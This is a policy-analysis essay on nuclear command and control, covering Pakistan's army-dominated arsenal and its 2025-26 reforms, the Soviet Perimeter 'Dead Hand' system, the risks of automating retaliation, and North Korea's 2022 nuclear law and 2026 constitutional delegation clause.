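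To illustrate the trade-off, suppose ten officers each command one nuclear missile. In a crisis, each has a 2 per cent chance of firing without an order and a 90 per cent chance of firing when ordered. The chance that at least one fires without an order is about 18 per cent. If every launch also needs a second officer with the same odds, that chance falls to about 0.4 per cent. The chance that a given missile fires when ordered also falls, from 90 to 81 per cent. This assumes the two officers decide independently, but a false report that an enemy had destroyed the capital could convince both to fire.

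A ruler who fears a coup has a harder problem, because whole units may disobey together, and a second officer is no protection if he is in the same plot. Rulers usually guard against coups by setting up rival forces, limiting communication between branches and promoting officers for loyalty instead of merit. These measures, which *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* (Brown, Fariss and McMahon, 2015) calls coup-proofing, also make an army worse at fighting. They make a nuclear force less likely to work when ordered, because it needs good communications and competent officers.

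Since the 1970s, analysts have also discussed the possibility of a "nuclear coup", in which officers who want to overthrow a government seize some of its nuclear weapons. Loyal troops might then hesitate to attack the plotters, and foreign governments would have to deal with them. The plotters might not need to be able to set off a warhead, as long as nobody else was sure they couldn't. A ruler who kept the weapons could use the same uncertainty against the rebels.

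### The 1999 coup

In October 1999, a year after Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons, its army removed the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, and the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, took power. The coup was bloodless, but India put its forces on high alert. Todd Sechser's *Pakistan Coup Underscores Nuclear Dimension* (Carnegie Endowment, 1999) warned that in a less united army, rival factions would probably fight over the arsenal as a symbol of authority. A rush to seize warheads could then cause an accident or let terrorists steal a weapon.

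Nobody fought over the weapons partly because the army already controlled the nuclear programme. Arceneaux's *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, which draws on interviews with Indian and Pakistani officials, describes how the army gained control. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto started the weapons programme in 1972, put a close friend in charge of the atomic energy commission and tried to keep the army out. In 1977 General Zia ul-Haq overthrew him, discovered the programme and placed it under military control. When Bhutto's daughter Benazir became prime minister in 1988, she had to agree not to change nuclear policy.

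A Pakistani newspaper had reported in April 1999 that the prime minister had final authority to launch nuclear weapons. Sechser called this authority merely symbolic, because the weapons had no code locks to enforce it. The coup therefore changed who led the government but probably not who could fire the weapons. The lack of a nuclear incident during the coup is much stronger evidence that the army was united than that the weapons were safe.

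Sechser wanted the United States to consider giving India and Pakistan early versions of its nuclear safety devices. The United States had shared them only with its closest European allies, because it feared that helping new nuclear states would undermine the NPT. Whether it should share them more widely depends partly on whether the burden of controlling an arsenal deters states from acquiring one. If it does, giving the devices away would make a bomb more attractive to the next government considering one. Otherwise, withholding them only makes existing arsenals more dangerous.

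### The National Command Authority

In February 2000 Pakistan announced a National Command Authority (NCA) to set nuclear policy and oversee the weapons. The prime minister officially chairs it. A military body within it, the Strategic Plans Division, runs the arsenal from day to day. Arceneaux concludes that civilians have the legal authority over nuclear use but military commanders have the real authority.

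In peacetime the system puts preventing accidental or unauthorised use ahead of readiness to launch. Pakistan stores the fissile cores apart from the detonators, and the warheads apart from the missiles. At least two people must take part in every step towards a launch. After A. Q. Khan's sales came to light, the Strategic Plans Division set up its own security force and a screening programme for everyone who works with the weapons. The division checks their associates, politics, finances and health every two years.

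Some of these barriers are weaker than they sound. Analysts think Pakistan keeps the parts of a weapon no more than ten kilometres apart, and possibly at a single site. Khalid Kidwai, the general who ran the Strategic Plans Division from 2000 to 2013, has said that the weapons have locks with twelve-character codes. But another retired general, Mahmud Durrani, suggested in 2004 that the codes were kept at military bases, where officers could combine them on a commander's instructions. Technical teams on the bases can probably bypass the locks. Feroz Hassan Khan, a former official of the division, has written that the custodians must be able to launch even if no order reaches them.

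Most of this comes from retired officers, who want India to believe that Pakistan would fire even if it lost its leaders, and want the rest of the world to believe that the weapons are safe. Kidwai has called nuclear security in Pakistan "a non-issue". The two messages can both be true only if the controls are tight in peacetime and much looser in a war.

### When leaders let go

Narang (2019) argues in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that every nuclear state must at some point give its forces the physical ability to use the weapons, whoever has the legal authority, because a leader cannot personally fire a missile. He therefore considers it misleading to divide nuclear states, as specialists used to, into those that delegate and those that keep central control. States differ in when they give their forces this ability. Arceneaux builds on the same idea to define three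 types of command.

| Type | In peacetime | When forces get the ability to fire | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | Assembled weapons with few or no locks | Before any crisis | Accident or unauthorised use | United Kingdom |
| Conditional | Parts stored close together, with locks that custodians can bypass | Early in a crisis | Unintended escalation | Pakistan |
| Assertive | Parts dispersed, with extensive locks | Late in a crisis | Decapitation | India |

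A British submarine crew has everything it needs on board to launch its nuclear weapons. Narang notes that a state would delegate this ability in peacetime only if it had great confidence in its procedures or no confidence that it could keep in touch with its forces. He thinks Pakistan may briefly have been in the second position after its 1998 tests and during the Kargil War with India in 1999, when it had no dedicated nuclear command system.

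According to Arceneaux, a nearby enemy with much stronger conventional forces pushes leaders to delegate control of nuclear weapons, while a threat at home, such as a coup, pushes them to keep it. If a state faces neither, the choice depends on how independent its army is. Pakistan faces both, so its leaders keep control in peacetime and plan to delegate it early in a crisis. Britain and India face neither, in Arceneaux's view, so the difference between them comes from the independence of their armed forces.

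The theory correctly classifies nine out of ten cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researcher has to judge what counts as a serious threat at home or an independent army, and already knows which type of command each state has. A state's type of command can also change. Narang suggests that India may be moving towards earlier delegation, while Arceneaux expects India's civilian leaders to keep tight control even as it adopts missiles stored with their warheads attached.

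### The Nasr missile

India spent an average of about $44 billion a year on its armed forces in the two decades after the 1998 tests, and Pakistan about $8 billion. Pakistan's main cities and roads lie near the border, and Khan thinks Indian forces could break through within one to two weeks. India's army has also studied plans, known as Cold Start, to respond to a terrorist attack by quickly seizing a small amount of territory, in the hope that Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons over such a small loss.

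Pakistan responded with the Nasr, a short-range missile for use against invading troops. Kidwai said in 2015 that its purpose was to close the gap Indian planners thought they had found. But such a missile is useful only near the fighting, where Indian troops could overrun it or cut its crew's communications. Commanders therefore have a reason to assemble and move the missiles, and to give crews the ability to fire them, as soon as India mobilises and before anyone knows whether a war will start.

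Narang expects that once the missiles are in the field, few physical controls, if any, would stop their crews from firing. If the NCA could not be reached, each brigadier with a battery would have to judge whether the Indian advance threatened Pakistan's survival, and so would set a separate red line. Most would be making that judgment for the first time, in a war. India might also see the preparations as a sign that Pakistan was about to attack.

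Some of this danger is deliberate, because the risk of losing control is meant to help deter India. Early release is also not certain. Narang accepts that Pakistan might hold the batteries in secure places until late in a war, and nobody outside its command knows the actual plan. Still, the Nasr shows how choosing a weapon can commit a government to a particular way of commanding it. A government can wait much longer before giving orders to use long-range missiles kept deep inside the country.

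### The amendment of November 2025

Pakistan reorganised its high command in November 2025. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Twenty seventh Amendment Act, 2025* (2025) abolished the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, a post that coordinated the three services, and made the army chief head of all the armed forces. It also created a commander of a new National Strategic Command. The prime minister appoints the commander, who must be an army officer recommended by the army chief. The army chief, Asim Munir, is also a field marshal. The amendment lets a field marshal stay in uniform for life, protects him from prosecution and allows his removal only by the procedure for removing a president.

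The new commander serves for three years. The Express Tribune reported that the army chief can recommend a further three years, and that nobody can challenge the extension in court. General Aamer Raza was given the post in July 2026. *Pakistan Names New Nuclear Command Chief* (Banerji, 2026) describes him as loyal to Munir during the unrest of 2023. Banerji used to run the Pakistan desk of India's foreign intelligence service, so this is a rival's interpretation, but Raza's selection over several more senior generals is consistent with it.

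In August 2026 parliament passed a law that gives Munir operational command of all three services, according to Arab News' *Pakistan parliament gives chief of defense forces operational command over military* (2026). A second law, the National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026), transfers the role of the chairman of the joint chiefs in the NCA to the army chief and makes the strategic commander a member. The prime minister still chairs the NCA, which keeps the final say over nuclear use, according to The Quint's *General Aamer Raza’s Appointment Signals a New Military Order in Pakistan* (2026).

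The army already ran the arsenal, so the amendment mostly brought the law closer to practice. It probably makes a struggle between the services over the weapons less likely. But it worsens the dilemma for a prime minister who fears the army chief, because the officers who would carry out or ignore an order now owe their posts to the chief. Neither the amendment nor the NCA law specifies when field units get the ability to fire, so the pressure for early release is unchanged.

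### Whether the burden has stopped anyone

Bhutto had good reason to worry about who would control a Pakistani bomb. Generals had governed the country until the end of 1971, when it lost its eastern half in a war with India. He started the programme anyway, apparently because the defeat worried him more. He tried to solve the problem of control by keeping the army out of the programme, but this failed.

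Indian leaders had a milder version of the same worry. Arun Prakash, a retired admiral, told Arceneaux that civilians feared nuclear weapons would give the armed forces too much power at home. Until at least the mid-2000s, India's atomic energy department kept the fissile cores, a defence research agency kept the other parts, and the armed forces had only the aircraft and missiles. The scholar Gaurav Kampani argues that secrecy and such institutional obstacles delayed India in turning a test device into usable weapons. The burden of control therefore seems to have slowed India and affected how it built its arsenal, but it did not stop India from building one.

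Other rulers with reason to fear their officers also wanted the bomb. Park Chung-hee and Muammar Gaddafi had both come to power in coups, and Saddam Hussein worried that a larger army would endanger his regime. But these cases do not show how many other rulers the burden of controlling an arsenal deterred, and a ruler deterred for this reason would be unlikely to say publicly that he distrusted his army. Sweden's case offers little evidence on this question, because its government abstained for other reasons and had no cause to expect a coup.

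Brown and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing states that sought unconventional weapons with states that did not. They argue that coup-proofing weakens an army so much that extra spending on it adds little security. A ruler who faces a foreign threat then looks for substitutes, such as allies or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They tested this on worldwide data from 1970 to 2001. One measure was how far each state had divided its ground forces among separate organisations, a common way to stop any one of them from seizing power. The results supported the theory for both weapons and alliances.

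Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks reach the compatible conclusion in *Making It Personal* (2014) that personalist dictators, who don't share power with a party or an army, are more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons. Such a dictator has few colleagues who could object to the cost or the danger.

These findings count against the idea that the burden of control is a strong restraint, since the rulers who should feel it most seek the bomb more often, but they do not show that it has no effect. Fear of a coup could push some rulers towards a bomb and deter a smaller number. Chemical weapons are easier to make than nuclear ones and do far less damage if a unit rebels, so evidence about unconventional weapons in general may overstate the appeal of a nuclear arsenal. A ruler who starts a programme may also not think about control until the weapons are nearly ready, when he has already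 paid for them.

### Replacing officers with machines

Code locks reduce a ruler's need to trust officers not to fire without permission, and automated launch could also remove the need to trust them to fire when ordered. James Johnson, a researcher on nuclear weapons and AI, makes this argument about automation in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He writes that an authoritarian government that fears a coup or foreign interference might automate its nuclear forces so that only a small circle of trusted officials is involved. He gives China, North Korea and Pakistan as possible examples, and expects democracies to be more reluctant.

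Automated retaliation would appeal to a ruler who has coup-proofed his army. His officers may be poorly trained, the army's branches barely communicate, and he cannot be sure that anyone would retaliate if he were killed. Delegating launch authority to his officers, as Pakistan plans to do in a crisis, would mean arming the people he fears. A machine that fired after an enemy had killed him would deter that enemy without giving any general control of a nuclear weapon. North Korea, whose law provides for retaliation if an attack endangers its leadership, has a similar problem.

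However, Johnson is reasoning from incentives and does not cite a government that automated its launch system because it feared its own officers. His evidence on China is that it stores its warheads separately from its missiles and does not appear to have delegated launch authority. This is consistent with a wish for central control but is not a sign of automation. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, called Perimeter, but kept officers in it.

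Automation also changes whom a ruler must trust, but the ruler must still trust someone. Programmers write the rules for when the system fires, and one of them could add a hidden way to disable it or set it off. Technicians need regular access to test and repair it. Other people supply its data, and they can distort its output without touching a weapon. Johnson describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to warn of an American surprise attack. Because its data were biased, its output reinforced fears that Soviet leaders already had.

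Someone also has to switch the system on. If only the ruler can do it, an enemy can defeat the system by killing him before he does. If he leaves it on permanently, a fault could start a war in peacetime. If he gives a deputy the switch, he has delegated after all, and the deputy can release the whole arsenal instead of a single battery.

In the earlier example of ten officers, replacing them with a machine would remove the 10 per cent chance that an officer fails to fire when ordered. But the officers make separate mistakes, while a fault or sabotage in shared software could affect all ten missiles at once. A ruler might still prefer the machine, because he can check a small group of engineers more closely than a large officer corps. He would need engineers who are both skilled and loyal, though, and rulers who promote people for loyalty tend to have few of them.

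Automation could make a nuclear coup easier. Plotters today would have to win over or defeat the units that guard the weapons, and some officers might refuse to obey them. With an automated system, plotters would need only the control room and the codes.

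## The Soviet Perimeter system: retaliation with little human input

The best-documented attempt to automate nuclear retaliation is Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985. It was meant to ensure that surviving missiles would fire if an American attack killed the Soviet leaders or cut them off from their forces. In most accounts, a few officers were still involved, but the accounts differ on how much those officers could decide. One general said that nobody would have had to push a button.

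### How a launch would have worked

In peacetime, Soviet missiles were physically unable to carry out a launch order. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that the leadership first had to send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a later order to fire. Leaders could send this command after an alarm without committing to war. They would then wait for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before deciding whether to retaliate.

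The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch if the leaders were gone. Podvig's account and Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, together give roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure register nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
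3. The system checks whether it can still reach the General Staff, the highest military headquarters.
4. If it can't, and no order to stop arrives within a set time (15 minutes to an hour, depending on the account), launch authority passes to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The officers launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters. As the rockets fly over the country, they send launch orders straight to the surviving missiles.

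The evidence is strongest for the command rockets, because American intelligence tracked a test of them. On 13 November 1984, the Soviets launched two missiles 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine exercise. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) describes the test, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system and with American officials who confirmed key details. The General Staff sent a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station passed a launch order to a rocket at a test site, and the rocket relayed it in flight to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 then launched toward a target area in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"* also describes the two launches and reports that the system went on duty in January 1985.

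### Whether anyone had to push a button

Most of the evidence on the last step before launch comes from people who worked on the system. Two of them spoke to John Hines, who interviewed Soviet military planners for the Pentagon study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Valery Yarynich, a colonel whose job was to perfect the system, was the source for several later accounts. West Hawaii Today (2012) described his career.

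| Witness | Connection with Perimeter | Account of the automation |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, interviewed in 1992 | General responsible for the missile forces' control systems | Sensors would trigger the command rockets without anyone pushing a button |
| Viktor Surikov, interviewed in 1993 | Designed the automatic trigger with his staff | The military leadership rejected the trigger, and it never came into use |
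| Blair's unnamed Russian sources, 1993 | Designers and operators | A small team carried out mechanical procedures, and the rest was automatic |
| Valery Yarynich | Worked on the system before it entered service | Partly automatic |

Korobushin and Surikov contradict each other. Surikov said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected the trigger on Korobushin's advice. Korobushin may have been describing the design rather than the system in service. He was also arguing that American plans to attack the Soviet command would have been futile, which gave him a reason to make retaliation sound certain. Both records are summaries that Hines and colleagues prepared from notes, so some detail may have been lost.

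Soviet documents support Surikov. According to Podvig, they show that officials in the 1980s discussed letting the reserve command post fire automatically during a "threatening period", after telling the enemy that this mode was on. Too few leaders supported the idea, and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. But Podvig also says that outsiders do not know how much freedom the officers at the post would have had. A team trained to follow a procedure as soon as the indicators lit up might have exercised very little judgement, even though this arrangement would satisfy a modern promise of human control.

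### Why the Soviet Union combined a machine with officers

Soviet leaders from Leonid Brezhnev onwards feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, according to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of the journalist David Hoffman's research. In the 1970s they worried less about losing all their missiles. Podvig writes that they were fairly confident many would survive an attack, as long as a launch order could reach them. Yarynich later concluded from computer models that command systems were more vulnerable than the rockets and warheads.

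Perimeter was also meant to influence Soviet leaders' behaviour. Former Soviet officers said it reduced the pressure to fire on an uncertain warning, because a leader could switch it on and wait. This helps explain why the Soviet Union kept it secret, even though a threat of certain retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it.

The machine and the officers each guarded against the other's errors. The officers received authority only when the sensors and the communications check agreed, so they could not act on a rumour or a broken telephone line. If the equipment seemed to be wrong, they could hold back. This suited a state that had kept tight central control of its nuclear weapons from the beginning. Soviet engineers designed the wider command system to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

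The United States relied more on delegation. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's equipment was built to check for almost the same conditions.

### What is known of its present status

Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was still spending heavily to keep Perimeter on alert. Military Review, a weak source, says that a modernised version was on duty from December 1990 until June 1995. Even if that is true, a successor could have replaced it.

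IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation both reported in 2009 that the system was still active, but both were repeating one article in Wired magazine, for which Yarynich was a main source. In December 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that Perimeter existed and was on duty. He was in a position to know, but he also had reason to want foreign governments to believe it.

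Podvig wrote in February 2025 that Russian command procedures were probably still much like the Soviet ones. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons when it has reliable data that missiles are on their way, before any explode, but Podvig notes that this may be meant mainly to keep an attacker uncertain. Some form of Perimeter therefore probably survives, but how automated it is remains unknown.

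### Whether automation makes a small arsenal credible

Systems like Perimeter could encourage proliferation. A small nuclear state would normally guard against counterforce and decapitation strikes with more missiles, early-warning satellites and several protected headquarters. If a machine could make retaliation nearly certain, the state might need fewer of all three, which would lower the cost of an effective deterrent for a government deciding whether to build a bomb.

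A calculation shows when this would work. One Soviet document assumed that about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack. Suppose that each missile in a small arsenal has the same chance of surviving, independently of the others. The chance that at least one missile is fired is then the chance that at least one survives, multiplied by the chance that a launch order gets through. The table assumes, hypothetically, that the order gets through half the time without automation and 95 per cent of the time with it.

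| Missiles | Chance that at least one survives | Chance of retaliation without automation | Chance of retaliation with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 19% | 37% |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| 20 | 96% | 48% | 91% |

If the command system is unreliable, doubling the arsenal from 10 missiles to 20 raises the chance of retaliation by only eight percentage points, while automation raises it by 36. Without automation, no number of extra missiles could raise the chance above 50 per cent. But a state with three missiles would probably still fail to retaliate, however good its automated system was, and automation would add little if orders already got through nine times in ten. In practice, the missiles are also unlikely to survive independently of one another, since an enemy that can find one hidden launcher can probably find others.

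The Soviet Union used Perimeter to supplement its large missile force and ordinary command system, not to replace either. The country had thousands of warheads ready to fire, and its planners expected 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive and destroy 80 targets in the United States. At the same survival rate, a force of 20 launchers would have three left. The ordinary command system had several backup headquarters and many communication channels. Korobushin said that this system had cost billions of roubles and could send an order from Moscow to every launch site in 13 seconds.

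The claim about warning is more convincing. A state that waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates could do without the satellites and large radars that detect missiles in flight. It would still need a reason to switch the system on, but a visible crisis might be enough.

No small state has published the cost of such a system, so the next table gives only a rough judgement of what such a state could afford.

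| What Perimeter depended on | Could a small state afford it? | Does modern computing make it cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles that survive an attack | With difficulty, as silos, mobile launchers and submarines are expensive | Hardly at all |
| A protected command post and links to the missiles | Probably, if the distances are short | Somewhat, because networks can reroute messages around damage |
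| Command rockets | Yes if it already builds missiles, though buried cables or radio aircraft might do | A little |
| Sensors for nuclear explosions | Yes | Yes, especially in combining their readings |
| Software to apply the launch conditions | Yes | Yes, but the original rules were simple |
| Realistic testing | Only in part | Partly, through simulation |

Computing thus helps most with the parts that were already fairly cheap. The Soviet Union put its command rockets in silos that, by Korobushin's figures, could withstand more than twice as much pressure as its ordinary missile silos, and better software does not reduce the cost of building them. Testing is also a problem, because the 1984 exercise used two long-range missiles and a state with ten could not often repeat it. Foreign intelligence services would also be watching the tests.

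A government without a bomb faces its largest obstacles before automated retaliation becomes relevant. Automation does not produce fissile material or protect a programme from attack before the first weapon is ready. It would therefore be more useful to a state that already has a vulnerable capital and missiles likely to survive an attack. It could still affect the decision to seek a bomb if leaders believed that a handful of weapons would be enough. Iraqi and Libyan officials similarly underestimated other parts of the work.

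Retaliation also has to look certain to the enemy. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation is hard to demonstrate because it consists of software. They compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who tears out the steering wheel gains nothing if the other driver can't see that it is gone. A state could announce its system, as Soviet officials considered doing, but the enemy might not believe it, because a state could make the same announcement without having built one.

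### Who would accept the risk

Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that automation would appeal most to states that feared for their ability to retaliate. A secure state has little to gain from extra speed and would mainly add a risk of accidents. To an insecure state, failing to respond to a real attack may seem more dangerous than responding to a false one. Horowitz (2026) developed this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, concluding that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to integrate AI in dangerous ways. He suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted than the United States. He also expects autocrats who distrust their soldiers to accept more risk.

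Horowitz presents this as a prediction, since there is very little evidence yet of how states will use AI in their nuclear forces. The Soviet case supports it only in part. Fear of decapitation led Soviet leaders to build Perimeter, but the same leaders turned down the fully automatic version in the 1980s, when they were badly frightened. Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party official who took part in Korobushin's interview, said his department had treated the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night. Fear may have been enough for them to automate most of the process, but not the last step.

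Surikov told Hines that well-informed Soviet officials doubted their forces could absorb an attack and respond, and so preferred to strike first. Podvig disagrees, and writes that the Soviet Union had no plan for a first strike against American strategic forces. Whoever is right, such doubts could push a government towards firing early or delegating authority, as well as towards automation.

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the American specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed such a system for the United States, one of the most secure nuclear powers. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles would leave a president too little time to recognise an attack, choose a response and send the order. They suggested that the country might need an AI system that could do this quickly, using responses decided in advance. Perimeter was meant to let leaders wait for explosions,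 but a system built to respond faster than a president could would have to act on warning, when the evidence of an attack is weaker.

Others doubt that any government would hand a launch decision to a machine. Horowitz argues that leaders want to keep control of escalation, so they avoid arrangements that limit their choices, and that armed forces test their equipment strictly and want full control of their most destructive weapons. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted the new B-21 to have a crew, particularly for nuclear missions. The Soviet decision also supports this view.

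A government can still get close to an automatic launch without deciding to have one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final decision to fire, but they trusted an incorrect signal from their automated radar. Officers in a bunker, cut off from their superiors and seeing nuclear explosions indicated on a display, would have even less basis for disagreeing with the machine.

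Horowitz thinks the risk is highest early in a technology's life, when confidence in it exceeds its reliability. People may later trust it too little, until experience corrects their expectations. He cites his research with Lauren Kahn, which found that people who know a little about AI tend to be overconfident in it. If that also applies to governments, a new nuclear state with few specialists would be a poor judge of the technology.

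### False alarms and hacking

People caught several false alarms in the Soviet command system. In January 1978 the commander of a radar station in the Far East showed a visiting party official how his equipment worked by running training data on the live computer. This sent a warning of a Chinese missile attack to every higher headquarters, including the General Staff, and an army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. A few years earlier, a technical fault had sent some thirty missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, because the others recognised the mistake. If computers running the same program had been in charge of all the centres, they would all have obeyed.

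The best-known false alarm was in September 1983, when a satellite system reported several American missile launches and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be false. An investigation reportedly found that software had misread the signal in difficult light. Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig considers this exaggerated, because more senior officers would probably have spotted the error too, and at most they would have sent the preliminary command. That would have switched Perimeter on, but unlike a system that fires on warning, Perimeter would not have launched missiles without nuclear explosions.

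A system that waits for nuclear explosions could still retaliate by mistake. In a war, conventional bombs could cut communications with the capital, and a single nuclear weapon could go off by accident or on the orders of a rogue commander. Both of Perimeter's main conditions might then be met without a nuclear attack on the country. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against one explosion, because they would have presumed it was accidental. An automatic system would need a rule for this, such as a minimum number of explosions, and an enemy that learned the number could try to stay below it.

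Designers would not need to write every rule for a learning system, but they would need examples to train it on, and there are no records of real nuclear attacks. They would have to use simulations, and the system could make unpredictable errors when an actual crisis looked different. AI has become far more capable since Horowitz and colleagues judged in 2019 that machine learning was too immature for such work, but the shortage of real examples remains. Ordinary software also fails in ways its makers did not expect. In 2007, eight American F-22 fighters lost their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the International Date Line.

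An enemy could also cause errors deliberately. It might feed false readings to the sensors, tamper with the data used to train the system or break into the software. If it could secretly disable the system, the state would be relying on a deterrent that no longer existed. A third party that wanted a war could try to set the system off. Keeping the equipment off outside networks makes such attacks harder, though technicians would still need access.

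These dangers give a government good reason not to buy such a system, since a mistaken launch would probably lead to its own destruction. But some governments might see the dangers as an advantage. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a state facing a much stronger conventional enemy could use uncertainty about what would trigger a launch to limit how far the enemy dared to go. Pakistan applies similar reasoning to its Nasr missile. Horowitz has proposed that states agree to keep a human in control of launch, but he accepts that the states least confident in their forces would be the least willing to sign.

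The same uncertainty could make it harder to acquire the bomb. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, automation raises both *B* and *L*, the harm that a rival expects from living with the new arsenal. A neighbour that might have tolerated a few bombs under a cautious government could decide to attack before they were connected to an automated system. The government seeking the bomb could avoid this by keeping its plans for automation secret, but the system would then lose most of its value as a threat. It would still offer the benefit that Soviet officers described, which was to put leaders under less pressure to fire first.

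## North Korea: delegated launch in a small arsenal

North Korea has good reason to fear a decapitation strike, because Kim Jong Un alone commands its nuclear weapons and South Korea openly plans to strike the North's leaders in a war. A 2022 law orders nuclear retaliation if an attack endangers the North's command system, and the constitution now lets Kim delegate the use of nuclear weapons. Neither text is evidence that North Korea has built anything like the Soviet Perimeter system.

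### The law and the constitution

North Korea's parliament adopted the law on nuclear forces on 8 September 2022. Article 3 gives sole command to Kim Jong Un as head of the State Affairs Commission, the highest government body, and creates a nuclear command organisation to assist him. If an attack places the command system "in danger", the article requires that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", under an "operation plan decided in advance" (Davenport 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*).

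This condition covers more than Kim's death. An enemy could endanger the command system by cutting its communications while Kim was still alive, and the order also applies to non-nuclear attacks. The law also allows North Korea to strike first. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists an imminent attack on the nuclear command body as one ground for nuclear use.

Parliament revised the constitution on 23 March 2026. Article 89 now gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. The 2023 version gave him command of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) prints both versions. Its commentary uses "should" instead of "may"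 in one place, which would mean that Kim is instructed to delegate.

South Korea's unification ministry released the revised text in early May, and many news reports then conflated it with the 2022 law. *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cited the Telegraph and presented the words "automatically and immediately" as a new constitutional provision. *North Korea 'will fire nuclear weapon' if Kim is killed* (The News International, 2026) correctly attributed those words to the nuclear law, but still reported that the constitution now required a nuclear strike if a foreign enemy assassinated Kim.

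The official text does not support these reports. North Korea posted it on the state website Naenara on 10 November 2026 (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*). Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* describes a nuclear provision that gives Kim command and the power to delegate. That article and The Korea Times' *North Korea posts revised constitution online on propaganda website* (2026) found that the text largely matched the ministry's version. They disagree about small changes to the rules on cabinet meetings, but neither reports a change to the nuclear provision. The constitution therefore permits delegation, but the order for an automatic strike comes from the 2022 law.

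### Whether "automatically" means a machine

A law can make something automatic without involving a machine. In many countries, a deputy automatically takes over when the president dies, and officials carry out every step. Similarly, a North Korean general who lost contact with Kim could open a safe and follow a written plan. The law refers to a plan decided in advance, so its wording fits orders to officers at least as well as it fits software.

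*Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* (Smith, 2022) quotes Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, who thought a technical system like the Soviet one was unlikely for the time being. He expected North Korea to rely on organisational steps instead. For example, a senior party official might confirm that Kim had died in a war, which would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

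Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence analyst, disagrees in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*. Lee thinks that reading delegation into the 2022 law goes too far and that the order probably refers to something similar to Perimeter. But Lee is describing North Korea's aims rather than an existing system, and expects it to try to build one in the long term if its technology allows. Article 89 explicitly mentions delegation, which has weakened Lee's case.

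Outsiders know very little about the equipment. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK's NC3 System*, written while North Korea's 2013 nuclear law was still in force, could not establish whether the country had completed a nuclear command and communications system or was even building one. Kim called for more military use of AI at a party congress in early 2026, but that general instruction is not evidence that the launch system uses AI.

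North Korea could carry out the 2022 order in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | Who would order the launch | How an enemy could defeat it | Likely cause of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named successor | An official who confirms Kim's death | Kill the official too | A false report of Kim's death |
| Delegation under Article 89 | The nuclear command organisation | Kill its members or cut their links to the missiles | Officials who misjudge an attack |
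| Standing orders to missile units | Local commanders | Destroy the launchers | A communications failure that looks like an attack |
| Partly automated system | A machine, or officers following its signals | Disable the sensors or radio links | A fault or a false reading |

### New policy or existing plan

The Institute for the Study of War thinks North Korea may be moving towards a decentralised command. It notes that North Korea had never mentioned delegation in connection with its nuclear forces before. 38 North's *Quick Take* judges it highly probable that nothing has changed in practice. It argues that North Korea has most likely had plans for years to let others launch if an attack killed Kim, and that Article 89 makes those plans public in broad terms.

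The word "delegate" seems to be new, but the 2022 law already ordered a strike in circumstances where Kim might be dead. Unless a machine was to launch that strike, somebody else must have had authority to do so. This favours 38 North's reading, although nobody outside North Korea has seen the plans.

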